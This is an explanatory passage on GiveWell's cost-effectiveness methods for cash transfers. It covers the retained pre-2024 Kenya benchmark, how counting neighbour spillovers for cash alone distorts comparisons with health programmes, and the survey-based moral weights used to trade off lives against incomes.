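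For now, GiveWell has kept the old benchmark, which it describes as its pre-2024 estimate of the effects of cash in Kenya. This keeps old and new ratings comparable, but the unit is now a fixed number that no longer matches the current estimate for any real programme.

The revision also made it harder to compare programmes fairly. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) raises the question of whether health programmes that increase people's spending should get credit for similar benefits to neighbours. Suppose GiveWell values cash at 1 and a health programme at 10, and each estimate leaves out benefits to neighbours that are 60% as large as the benefits it counts. The ratio of 10 is correct because the omissions cancel. If GiveWell corrects only the estimate for cash, that estimate becomes more accurate, but the ratio falls to 6.25 and is now wrong. A GiveWell employee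 told a reader that the organisation expected smaller effects from health programmes, because they don't bring a large amount of money into whole villages at once, but planned to look into the question.

GiveWell's absolute estimates also depend on relative values. To compare saving lives with raising incomes, it uses moral weights based partly on surveys of how donors, staff, and people in Kenya and Ghana would make this trade-off. GiveWell thinks these surveys have significant limitations, and it lists the relative value of lives and incomes among its main uncertainties about cash transfers.
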